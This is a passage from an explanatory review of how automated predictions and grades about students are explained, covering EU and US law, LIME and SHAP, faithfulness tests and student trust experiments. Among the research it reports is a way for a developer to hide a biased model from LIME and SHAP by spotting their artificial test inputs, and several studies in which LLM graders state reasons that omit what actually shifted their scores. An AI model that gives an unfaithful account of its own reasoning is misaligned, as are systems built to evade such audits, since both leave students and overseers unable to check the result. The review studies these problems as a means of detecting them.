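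In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had reached its result. The Court held that a person in her position is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

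The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about Dana's missing problem sets. Several counterfactuals may fit the same student, so a school that chose only the most convenient one would give a true but misleading explanation.

The words "actually applied" could be a problem for post hoc explanations, whether from a simpler model or from an LLM that writes a paragraph justifying a mark. The Court did not rule on either technique, but its wording gives a student grounds to ask how the school knows the explanation is correct.

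Under the same ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access. The formula may therefore remain hidden from the student, but the company cannot make that decision alone.

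### The United States

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 lets parents inspect their child's education records at schools and universities that receive federal education funds. This right passes to the student at 18 or on entering higher education. The school must comply within 45 days. Federal regulations also require it to answer reasonable requests for an explanation or interpretation of the records.

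A risk score that a school keeps about a named student seems to be an education record, even if a company stores it on the school's behalf. A parent could then see the score and ask what it means. But the school's duty to interpret the record does not require it to explain the model. The school might satisfy that duty by saying that "high" means a probability of failing above 60%, without saying which factors put the student above that threshold.

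Under FERPA, a parent can ask a school to correct inaccurate or misleading information in their child's records, and can have a hearing if the school refuses. Courts have understood this as a way to correct recording mistakes, not to argue that a student deserved a better grade. Dana's father could use it to show that she handed in a problem set, but not to dispute the weight that the system puts on missing work. He also could not sue the school under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled out private lawsuits under the law in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002).

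State AI laws add little protection for students whose teachers see predictions about them on a dashboard. Texas has a general AI law, in force since January 2026, that requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but a student does not interact with a dashboard that only her teacher sees. Illinois bars its community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction for a course, but this does not restrict predictions about students. California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, including those about admissions, educational credentials and expulsion. The rules apply to businesses, which have until January 2027 to comply, but not to public schools.

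Colorado's 2024 law came closest to the European approach. As enacted, it would give people notice of AI's role in important decisions about education, the principal reasons for a decision against them, and a chance to correct the data and appeal. The state legislature later postponed the law's original start date of February 2026.

The American Constitution may require more than these statutes, as a dispute over teachers' jobs showed. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated each teacher's effect on students' test scores. SAS, the company that ran it, treated the calculations as trade secrets. The district used the ratings in dismissal decisions, and the teachers' union sued.

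In May 2017 a federal court allowed the union's claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. Public employees who can lose a protected job are entitled to due process, which includes a fair chance to challenge the grounds for their dismissal. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. The judge noted that a score might be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others, which gave the district a reason to leave errors uncorrected. The court rejected the union's other claims, including that the ratings were too irrational to be lawful.

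The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could independently verify them. SAS kept its algorithm secret, so the case established no general right to see an algorithm, and the settlement limits the case's force as precedent. Under the court's reasoning, a public body that cannot let people check a score may have to stop using it against them.

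That reasoning may not extend to students' grades. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a medical school did not have to hold a hearing before dismissing a student for poor academic work, and American courts are generally reluctant to second-guess academic judgements. A student could argue that an unverifiable score is not an academic judgement, but the court in the Houston case did not decide that question.

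The Houston teachers needed to reproduce a calculation, and a counterfactual would not have shown them whether the code had a fault. The full code would have told the Austrian customer very little, since they needed a short account of why the credit check went against them. Both rulings depended on whether a person could challenge the result, and neither court asked whether an explanation made anyone trust the system.

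### Official guidance

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. It states that people should know when AI informs a decision about them and should be able to ask for the reasons. It also accepts that the right amount of transparency depends on context, because disclosure can conflict with privacy or security. UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) advises schools to check that tools are ethically and pedagogically suitable before adopting them, and recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom. Neither document is binding on governments or gives students rights they can enforce.

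Bellas and colleagues, whose report for the Commission's education network is also only advice, try to turn the law into school practice. For automated grading, they recommend giving teachers an explanation of each mark and students the rubric with its descriptors and weightings. They also recommend that the school decide beforehand whether the developer, the teacher or someone else is responsible for an error. They expect teachers to be able to justify to students and parents why they use a particular tool, and feature attributions cannot provide that justification.

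A student might ask why she received a lower mark than a classmate. A full explanation could disclose the classmate's work. The school can avoid this by comparing her work with the rubric or with an invented answer that would have earned full marks.

### Who must tell Dana what

Suppose Dana goes to a state school in the EU in December 2026, and her flag leads only to an offer of extra lessons. The school must already have told her family in plain language that it uses her data to predict results. If she asks, it must give her a copy of the data, which should include the score and the record of missing problem sets. She can also have a false entry corrected. The school probably does not have to explain how the system weighed the data, because Article 22 does not cover this kind of decision.

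If the school instead let the score alone bar Dana from the advanced physics course, it would need a legal basis. She could ask for a person to reconsider, and for an account of how the system used her data that meets the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a teacher made the final decision after genuinely weighing the score, the data protection rules on automated decisions would no longer clearly help her. Article 86 should fill this gap, from December 2027 for a new system and by August 2030 for an older one in a state school.

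At a publicly funded school in the United States, Dana's parents could see the score, ask what it meant and dispute a wrong entry. In most states the school would not have to tell them beforehand that a prediction existed, so they would have to know to ask.

In all of these cases, the company's source code and exact weights can usually be kept from Dana, as can other students' records. The accuracy information might help her most, but under Article 13 it goes to the school, and neither Article 26 nor Article 86 expressly requires the school to pass it on. Dana could receive a lawful explanation of her flag that mentions the missing problem sets, without learning that most of the students flagged in the system's test had passed.

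## Technical tests of whether explanations describe the model correctly

The arguments for explaining a model's output depend on the explanation being correct. European data protection law also calls for correct explanations, since it entitles people to an account of the procedure actually applied to their data. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Dana's teacher can judge only plausibility. Missing problem sets are a believable reason for failing physics, but the dashboard doesn't show whether the software relied on them. Checking that requires experiments on the model, and interpreting the results requires knowing how the explanation was produced.

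### How the main methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) puts a simple model in place of a complex one around a single case. Suppose a neural network puts Dana's risk of failing at 70%. LIME generates thousands of artificial students by making small changes to her record, such as one more missing problem set or two fewer logins, and runs the network on each. It gives more weight to the artificial students who resemble Dana most. It then fits a readable model, such as a linear regression, to the network's predictions for these students, and the weights in that model are the explanation. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, write this as finding the simple model g′ that minimises

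L(g, g′, π) + Ω(g′)

Here g is the network, π measures closeness to Dana, L is the gap between the two models' predictions near her, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The result holds only for students similar to Dana, and it depends on LIME's settings. By default, LIME keeps at most ten inputs, so it leaves out an eleventh even if that input matters. LIME also generates the artificial students at random, so a second run can produce somewhat different weights.

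SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the network predicts a 20% risk for Dana with no information about her, 50% given only her missed assignments, 30% given only her infrequent logins, and 70% given both. Together, the two facts raise the predicted risk by 50 percentage points. Each fact's share of that rise depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages over every order.

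| Order in which the facts arrive | Points added by missed assignments | Points added by few logins |
|---|---|---|
| Missed assignments first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Few logins first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 15 |

The shares, 35 and 15, add up to the 50-point rise. For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

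The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so the value for missed assignments is ½ × 30 + ½ × 40 = 35.

Alone, the two facts add 30 and 10 points. The other 10 of the 50 points arise only because the facts occur together, and SHAP splits them evenly, so the 35 points for Dana's missing work include 5 from this interaction. Her risk would not necessarily fall by 35 points if she handed in the work. SHAP compares knowing that the work is missing with knowing nothing about it, whereas knowing that it is complete might bring the prediction well below 30%.

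An exact SHAP calculation needs a prediction for every possible group of inputs. With 110 inputs there are about 10³³ groups, so practical versions use a sample. KernelSHAP, a common version, keeps some of the student's real values and replaces the rest with values drawn at random from other students. This can produce impossible students, such as one who watched six hours of video without logging in, and the network's predictions for them may be meaningless. LIME's artificial students have the same weakness. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work showing that a developer can exploit this weakness to hide a biased model, by building software that detects artificial cases and gives innocuous predictions for them, so that the LIME and SHAP results look harmless. The paper also reviews evidence that SHAP's results shift when a developer codes the same information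 differently, for instance attendance in bands instead of days.

To find a counterfactual, a widely used program called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) invents k alternative versions of a student, c₁ to cₖ, and minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(g(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first term pushes the prediction towards the desired result y, the second keeps each version close to the real student x, and the last makes the versions differ from one another. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, so two developers who choose different values can get different "smallest" changes for the same student. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) instead searches for what must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same.

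A counterfactual is the easiest of these explanations to check. Dana's school could add two more problem sets to a copy of her record and run the software again. If the flag clears, the explanation is true of the model.

### Five methods applied to the same students

No one can look up the true reasons for a neural network's predictions, so researchers often compare explanation methods with one another. A 2022 study by Swamy's group at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, used records from five of the university's online courses. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as how late a student watched the lectures. For a course in digital signal processing, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed) was 93.9%. The network used data from the whole course, whereas an early warning system would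 have less data.

The researchers picked 100 students from each course, half of whom had failed, and explained the prediction for each student with LIME, DiCE, CEM and two versions of SHAP. They included both versions of SHAP as a check, because such similar methods should give similar results, and they did. DiCE's results were fairly close to SHAP's, while LIME and CEM differed from the other methods and from each other. In the signal processing course, LIME gave no importance to what students did in the early weeks, but CEM picked out their video-watching in week 1. The five methods' lists of the five most important inputs contained 13 different inputs out of a possible 25, so the lists partly overlapped.

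In a plot of the results for all five courses, the points clustered by explanation method rather than by course, so the method affected the reasons more than the course did. A university that replaced LIME with SHAP could therefore give its tutors different reasons for flagging the same students, even though the predictions had not changed.

Part of the gap comes from LIME's default limit of ten inputs, which the researchers did not change. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the prediction changes for inputs similar to the student's, SHAP divides the difference between the student's prediction and an average prediction among the inputs, and DiCE finds changes to the inputs that would switch the prediction between pass and fail. If a dashboard labels any of these results "reasons", instructors can't tell which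 kind they are seeing.

The 2022 comparison also used only the size of each input's importance, not its direction. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, kept the direction for part of their analysis of nine courses. They found a worse disagreement in one pair of courses, where LIME linked starting quizzes early to passing and SHAP linked it to failing. The two methods tended to agree on the broad types of behaviour that mattered, but their lists of the ten most important inputs for the same course had little in common.

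The 2022 study tried to determine which methods were correct, as well as whether they agreed. The instructor of the signal processing course mapped which weeks built on which. Week 5 depended on week 4, so the researchers expected a good explanation of week 5 results to give weight to work done in week 4. LIME, SHAP and CEM all did so to some extent. Week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME's explanations did not reflect this. This approach compares explanations with the structure of the course, not with the network, so a faithful explanation would have failed the test if the network had ignored week 4.

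### What 26 educators trusted

For the 2023 study, the group also interviewed 26 university teachers of technical subjects. The researchers used the first five interviews to refine the questions and analysed the other 21. Each educator imagined teaching a course and picked the behaviours that best separated students who pass from those who fail. They then saw three unlabelled charts explaining a network's predictions and chose the one they found most trustworthy. One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers had corrupted the third by turning signs of passing into signs of failing. Each educator completed the task for two courses.

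| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the corrupted chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics (mapping and surveying), online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The 21 educators made 42 choices, one for each of their two courses, and picked the corrupted chart 12 times. Choosing at random would have produced about 14. Only three educators chose the same method for both courses.

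Swamy and colleagues suggest that people trusted whichever chart confirmed what they already believed. Their data only weakly support this, since the behaviours an educator had picked beforehand matched the chosen chart in only about 26% of cases. The charts may have been hard to judge because they showed averages over whole courses, and the researchers think that explanations of individual students might work better. The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts, but the participants had technical training, and most teachers would have less.

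After seeing the explanations, 18 of the 21 educators proposed at least one change to a course. In the scenario about moving a course online, 70% suggested altering the curriculum, for example by reordering the material. In the other scenario, 45% wanted to spread the problems differently over the term and 36% wanted shorter videos. They rated the findings behind these ideas as quite plausible, at about 4 out of 5. Nobody tried the changes on students, so their effect is unknown. The interviews show that people can get ideas from an explanation without being able to tell whether it is right, so teachers finding an explanation actionable is weak evidence of its quality.

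### What an attribution leaves open

In the SHAP example, missed assignments account for 35 points of the rise in Dana's predicted risk. That figure describes the network's calculation. It would be the same even if missing the assignments did her no harm and her two weeks in hospital caused both the missing work and the likely failure.

The educators in the EPFL interviews wanted to know whether watching more video helps students pass. They found it hard to accept that Swamy and colleagues could tell them only that time spent on video helped the network distinguish students who passed from students who failed. Some of the proposed changes make sense only if the behavior the network uses to predict failure also causes it. For example, pausing videos might go along with failure because struggling students pause more, in which case shorter videos would not reduce their difficulties.

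Overlapping data can also make explanations harder to interpret. Students who skip assignments usually log in less as well, so one network could rely mainly on assignments and another mainly on logins, and both could predict equally well. Faithful explanations of the two networks would then give a teacher different reasons for flagging the same student. The teacher has to ask the student what is wrong, and a school has to test what helps students in general, for example by sending reminders to a randomly chosen half of a year group and comparing the two halves' results.

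### Explaining an opaque model or using a readable one

These findings led the EPFL researchers to oppose the methods they had tested. Their position paper, *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023), argues that explanations for people must be fast, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent, and that current methods fall short. Some are too slow to use. In the 2022 study, the counterfactual methods took 30 minutes per student, so explaining every prediction in the largest course, with 5,643 students, would have taken one machine almost four months.

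*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* presents InterpretCC, a network designed to need less explaining. It selects a few inputs for each student and ignores the rest when it makes the prediction. The list of inputs used is therefore correct by design, though how the network uses them can remain unclear. The thesis reports no loss of accuracy. It also explores a way of training networks so that LIME-style methods give more consistent results, which is useful, although consistent results can still be wrong. Another part of the thesis uses an LLM to turn the output of such methods into plain-language advice, which can read fluently even when the underlying attribution is wrong.

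A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it. The 2022 study by Swamy and colleagues gives some evidence on whether such a model must be less accurate, although that was not its subject. Before training any network, the researchers used a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the assignment grades from the first two weeks and removed every student it gave a near-certain chance of failing. This reduced the number of students from 75,992 to 19,805. The researchers remark that the two-input model did comparably well on the removed students, about three-quarters of the total, while remaining interpretable. These were the easy cases, people who had signed up and soon left. The study did not try a simple model on the remaining students, so it does not show how much the network added where prediction was difficult. A school could likewise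 use a readable rule for the obvious cases and a complex model only for the others.

Even a small model is readable only if its inputs have a plain meaning, which is part of what Lipton called decomposability. One of the EPFL measures of how regularly a student works is the entropy of a histogram of their activity, so Dana would learn nothing from its weight even if she could see it.

### Whether an LLM's reasons are the real ones

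A small readable model cannot mark a free-form essay the way an LLM can, and when an LLM does the marking, the explanation is usually the reason it writes beside the mark. Kieser and colleagues point out that methods like SHAP are hard to apply to LLMs because of the computing power they need. Because LLM-written reasons can be unreliable, Yaacoub and colleagues propose using a separate program to check the labels that an LLM gives to exam questions. This check can show that a label is right, but not that the stated reason led to it.

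LLMs can readily justify a mark that they did not give. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of essay scoring, gives an LLM an essay with its correct level on a scale from 0 to 4 and asks it to explain why the essay merits that level. Some graders in the study learn to produce a level and a justification together. This kind of training does not ensure that the justification describes how the grader arrives at its score.

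Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) measured how similar in meaning LLMs' reasons for their scores are to human markers' reasons in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*. High similarity would make an LLM's reasons plausible, but it would not show that they describe how the LLM scored, because an LLM could write what a human marker would write and score on some other basis.

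#### Removing the evidence

If a sentence influenced a score, deleting it should change the score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that read transcripts of 15-minute stretches of maths lessons and scored the teacher's feedback to pupils from 1 to 7. The researchers trained smaller language models for the task and used SHAP to find the sentences that most influenced each score. They also asked nine LLMs for a score and the ten sentences that most influenced it. They then removed these sentences one at a time and scored the transcript again.

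The SHAP list and the LLM's own list usually shared only one or two sentences out of ten. When the researchers deleted the LLMs' sentences from the transcripts and had the smaller models score what remained, the scores changed much less than when they deleted SHAP's sentences. Deleting random sentences barely changed the scores, so both kinds of list contained some real information. The paper concludes that SHAP is the more faithful method and that LLM rationales are unreliable as justifications for scores.

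The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On the models that each list was meant to explain, the average effects were almost equal, at 0.018 points per deleted sentence for SHAP and 0.017 for the LLMs' choices on a seven-point scale. The models also performed poorly. The best was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the same middling score. Its scores hardly varied between lessons, so there was little for an explanation to describe. The LLMs also only listed sentences, whereas a student would get a written comment.

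Deletion can cause problems when the model is an LLM. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an LLM may disregard the text and answer from its training, or behave oddly when parts of the text are missing, for example by refusing to answer. A score that changes after a deletion may therefore be a reaction to the damaged text. An unchanged score is easier to interpret. If a comment attributes a lost mark to a missing unit, but the mark stays the same when someone adds the unit, the missing unit was probably not the real reason. A teacher can try this on a few scripts without any technical knowledge.

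#### Planting a reason

Another test adds an irrelevant detail to the input and checks whether the LLM's explanation mentions it when it affects the output. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues had six LLMs pick the better of two texts and give a reason. Each text carried an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. When the texts were answers to factual questions, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points in favour of the text with the newer date. With creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its reasons.

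Some models mentioned the influence more often, but not consistently. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers but only 5% for creative writing, although the date affected its judgments about as much in both. None of the texts was a student's work, and several of the models are now old. The result is still a concern for marking, because essays resemble creative writing more than factual answers, and the reasons given for creative writing were least likely to mention the influence.

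*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested two LLMs that were told to judge only content and to ignore grammar and informal language. Each LLM marked 20 essay answers in standard English and again in a casual style with the same content. The casual versions lost 1.9 points out of 10 with one LLM and 1.2 with the other, while answers in mathematics and programming lost little or nothing. The researchers did not analyse the comments that came with the marks, but a comment that mentioned only content, as instructed, would have left out a reason for the lower mark.

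#### Looking inside the grader

Separate rubric marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument can explain a student's score by showing where she lost points, but only if the LLM judges each criterion on its own. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that three LLMs' scores in an undergraduate software engineering course agreed fairly well with human grades (correlations of 0.79 to 0.82), but their marks on the separate criteria mostly reflected a single overall judgement. Assessment researchers call this a halo effect, and human markers are prone to it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found it in LLM essay scoring, but leaves open whether LLMs are more prone to it than trained people.

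Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the scoring criteria in the internal calculations of 25 LLMs. They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese test of English writing and made copies that were each worse in only one respect, such as grammar. By comparing an LLM's internal states on the good and worsened versions, they obtained a pattern for each criterion. They then added one of these patterns to the LLM's calculations while it scored a worsened answer. If the LLM judged grammar separately, adding the grammar pattern should have raised the score of an answer with bad grammar much more than adding the vocabulary pattern did.

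The matching pattern beat the others by only 0.007 points, less than 2% of its total effect. The criteria left distinguishable traces in the longer tasks, but adding almost any of the patterns raised the overall score by a similar amount. If such a grader gave the feedback "you lost a point for grammar", that would describe the rubric better than how the grader calculated the score. The LLMs were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and most agreed only modestly with human markers, so commercial graders may behave differently. But the seven that agreed best with people showed the same result, so a vendor's figures on agreement with teachers are weak evidence of whether the sub-scores are separate.

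Two changes to the procedure may help. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking the LLM about each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which concerns LLMs that compare summaries, proposes having the LLM take notes on each criterion with quoted passages, then derive the score from those notes without changing them. This leaves less room for inventing reasons afterwards, although the LLM could still select passages that suit a first impression.

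The Duolingo English Test goes further and doesn't let an LLM set the final score. Huang and colleagues describe how the test divides writing ability into parts, so that any rating by an LLM can affect the total only through the part it belongs to. The company can then measure how much each part contributed. A test-taker could learn exactly how far her vocabulary rating lowered her score, but not why the LLM gave her that rating.

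## Experiments with students

An explanation of a grade can misdescribe how the software produced it, and students usually can't tell. To find out how explanations affect students, researchers randomly assign them to receive one explanation, a different one or none, then compare the groups' trust, sense of fairness or test scores. The best-known experiment of this kind grew out of a dispute over homework grades.

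### The regraded class

Kizilcec (2016) traces the experiment in *How Much Information?* to a large university class on human-computer interaction. Each teaching assistant marked all the homework of one group of students, and some assistants were harsher than others. Students complained, and the instructor calmed them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor released the original and adjusted grades. A retelling on The Living Library website names the instructor as Clifford Nass. It says that he emailed the class a full explanation of the algorithm and that some of the new complaints were angrier than the first ones.

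Kizilcec repeated the situation under controlled conditions in a course on Coursera, an online learning platform. Learners needed passing grades on their essays to earn a certificate, and they graded their own essays and one another's. An algorithm combined classmates' grades and corrected for harsh or unreliable graders. Of the 120 learners who took part, 17 did not grade their own essay or submitted it too late. The remaining 103 each saw one of three messages, chosen at random, beside their final grade.

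Learners answered four questions directly below their grade: how well they understood the calculation, how fair the grading was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. The trust score was the average of these answers, from 0 to 6. Learners counted as disappointed if the grade they had given their own essay was more than two points higher than the grade they received.

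| Level of explanation | What the learner read | Learners | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The grade, "which is the grade you received from your peers" | 39 | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | The grade comes from classmates' grades "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading", using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The adjustment allows for lenient or harsh markers and for each marker's skill. | 34 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
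| High | The medium text, plus each classmate's raw grade and the adjustments that led to the final grade | 30 | 2.77 | 3.89 |

An expectation maximization algorithm alternates between estimating the essays' true grades and each marker's bias until both estimates settle. The "prior" is an assumption about how grades in the class are spread. Few learners can have known what these terms meant. The low-transparency message was also slightly misleading because it left out the adjustment.

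Disappointed learners trusted the grading less than other learners did when they read the message with the least or most explanation, but about as much when they read the medium one. Averaged over all 103 learners, the level of explanation made no significant difference to trust. Without the grades learners gave themselves, the study would have appeared to show that transparency has no effect on trust.

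Kizilcec explains the role of expectations with a theory that people process information either superficially or carefully. A learner who gets about the grade she expected has little reason to study the message and relies on her general impression. A learner with a disappointing grade looks for a justification, so the content of the message matters to her. The medium message offered one by presenting the algorithm as a way to remove bias, which Kizilcec thinks may be necessary for an explanation to work. The result fits procedural justice theory. Expectations also seem to matter outside education. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment with a fake dating website, where users' wish to know how the AI worked depended on how well it had met their expectations.

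It is less clear why the extra figures reduced trust. They may have confused people, since learners who saw them rated their own understanding lower than learners who read only the procedure. They may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade and given learners a specific reason to object, such as seeing that the algorithm had lowered a classmate's 9.

The evidence for a "right amount" of transparency is weak. Kizilcec acknowledges the small sample, the reliance on self-report and the lack of interviews. All the learners were in one course, and the groups of 30 to 39 were split further into disappointed and other learners. The published tests compare disappointed learners with the others at each level of explanation, but do not directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the medium message more than the low or high one. The trust gap closed at the medium level partly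 because the other learners trusted that message less than the low one, a difference that may be due to chance.

Learners' expectations were also not randomly assigned. The disappointed learners had rated their own essays well above the ratings their classmates gave them, and overconfident people may react differently to explanations. One of the four trust questions was about understanding, which an explanation could improve without making learners more willing to rely on the grade.

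### Explanations of automated grades

No one seems to have repeated Kizilcec's experiment directly. The closest study is Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*. They first asked students what they needed to know, then tested a general written explanation of an essay-scoring system and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially the gap between it and the grade students had estimated for themselves. This agrees with Kizilcec's finding about disappointment but does not support the idea that an explanation offsets its effect. Kizilcec also found no overall effect of explanation, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

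*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 155 students in an introductory computing course. The students read short pieces of code and explained in plain English what the code did. A grader built on GPT-4 marked their answers and suggested improvements. Earlier research had found that students held mistaken theories about such graders, for example that they only look for keywords.

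The researchers told 81 of the students that the AI grader judged the overall meaning of an answer, was about as accurate as a human marker and was occasionally wrong, then quizzed them on this information. With each exercise, these students also saw how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how often it had been right. The other 74 students knew only that an AI was grading them.

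Students who read the statement rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others. But the students who read it had just passed a quiz on its claim that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so some may have been repeating what they had read. This was also the only significant difference among nine survey questions, so it could be due to chance. The students who read the statement were no more willing to let the grader mark their exams (0.78 compared with 0.84), and similar shares of both groups complained that it was too strict.

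Orgill and colleagues think the students may have been comfortable with automated grading even without an explanation, because they already used it in the course and could appeal to the staff about a wrong mark. If so, the appeals process had already reassured them in the way the explanation was meant to.

*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Telling students how SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs significantly raised their trust in an LLM's essay scores. The study also measured students' computational thinking, the ability to work through problems in the orderly way a computer requires. Trust was highest among students with middling ability and lower among those with more or less. Higher trust does not show that students can judge the scores better, since even the teachers in the EPFL interviews often trusted the corrupted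 chart.

### Whether an explanation makes AI seem as fair as a teacher

Two experiments in China asked students to imagine being graded by a teacher or by an AI, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 145 college students rated the fairness of both. Without an explanation, they rated the AI fairer than the teacher for an end-of-course assessment, on average 4.50 to 3.97. With an explanation, the ratings rose to 5.90 and 5.87, and the difference disappeared.

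Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 seventh-graders to imagine scoring 6 out of 10 on a set of maths exercises. The pupils considered the teacher fairer than the AI, and an explanation widened the gap. It raised the teacher's fairness rating from 3.17 to 3.99 on a five-point scale and the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11, a gain that was not statistically significant in the regression. The researchers had expected the explanation to narrow the gap.

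The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Chai and colleagues told students that the marker had provided a note explaining the grade but never showed it to them, so students could imagine a good explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed pupils a one-sentence reason, that they had lost four points for skipping steps. They also suggest that thirteen-year-olds are attached to their teachers in a way that college students are not. Their design has a serious weakness, because they assigned whole classes to conditions and had only one class in each. The result would look the same if the class that read the teacher's explanation happened to like its maths teacher.

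Students' existing opinions of their teachers may also affect how they view AI grading. In *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, a study of 228 college students in South Korea, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues (2025) link both a favourable grade and discontent with current grading to less reluctance about AI.

In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), an AI and teaching assistants both marked the projects of students in a small class. The AI gave higher grades, but 60% of the students considered the assistants' feedback fairer. Although 57% found the AI's feedback clearer and more transparent, 55% trusted the assistants more.

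In *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, 340 students chose repeatedly between hypothetical marking arrangements that differed in five ways, including evidence of reliability and the wait for a mark. Who did the marking influenced their choices most, and they consistently preferred a person and an AI working together. Students may therefore care more about whether a person has looked at their work than about receiving an explanation of a fully automated grade.

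### Recommended exercises

The stakes are lower when software only suggests the next exercise. Ooge, Kato and Verbert built a recommender for Wiski, a website with more than 1,000 multiple-choice maths exercises, and tested it on 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 (*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, 2022). After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more.

Twelve pupils received a real explanation: a statement that the exercise matched their level, a prediction of how many attempts they would need, and a bar chart of how many attempts similar pupils had needed. Another twelve received a placebo, a sentence saying that Wiski recommended the exercise because its algorithm had calculated it. The remaining thirteen received no explanation.

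The effect of explanations on trust depended on how the researchers measured it. Pupils with real explanations scored higher than either of the other groups on an average of questions about the site's competence, good intentions, honesty and transparency and about whether they intended to return. The groups did not differ significantly when asked directly whether they trusted the recommendations. Ooge and colleagues conclude that a single question cannot capture trust. But the combined score counts perceived transparency as part of trust, and an explanation raises perceived transparency almost by definition. In this study, perceived transparency had little connection with pupils' answers to the direct question. Pupils with real explanations also rated the site as more competent, so their higher combined score was not due only to the inclusion of transparency.

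The researchers also recorded what pupils clicked. Pupils without explanations accepted fewer recommendations than those with real ones, which the researchers interpret as a further sign of trust. Pupils given a placebo, a sentence with no useful information, also accepted more recommendations than pupils with no explanation, although their trust scores were no higher. One pupil wrote that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm", while others noticed that the sentence was uninformative. The groups were small, so the finding needs repeating, but it is a reason to compare explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation.

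The real explanation was also a simplification, though no pupil's grade depended on it. Pupils read that an exercise matched their level, but the algorithm first looked for exercises slightly above their level and then recommended those predicted to take the fewest attempts.

### What students learned

Whether a student learns from a practice website matters more to her than whether she trusts it. In *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, Angxuan Chen (2025) asked 39 university students, none of them native English speakers, to write an abstract for a research paper with the help of an AI chatbot. All of them had a dashboard that showed charts of their progress and scores from an LLM. For 22 of them, the dashboard also displayed the LLM's reasoning for each score, suggested improvements and answered questions.

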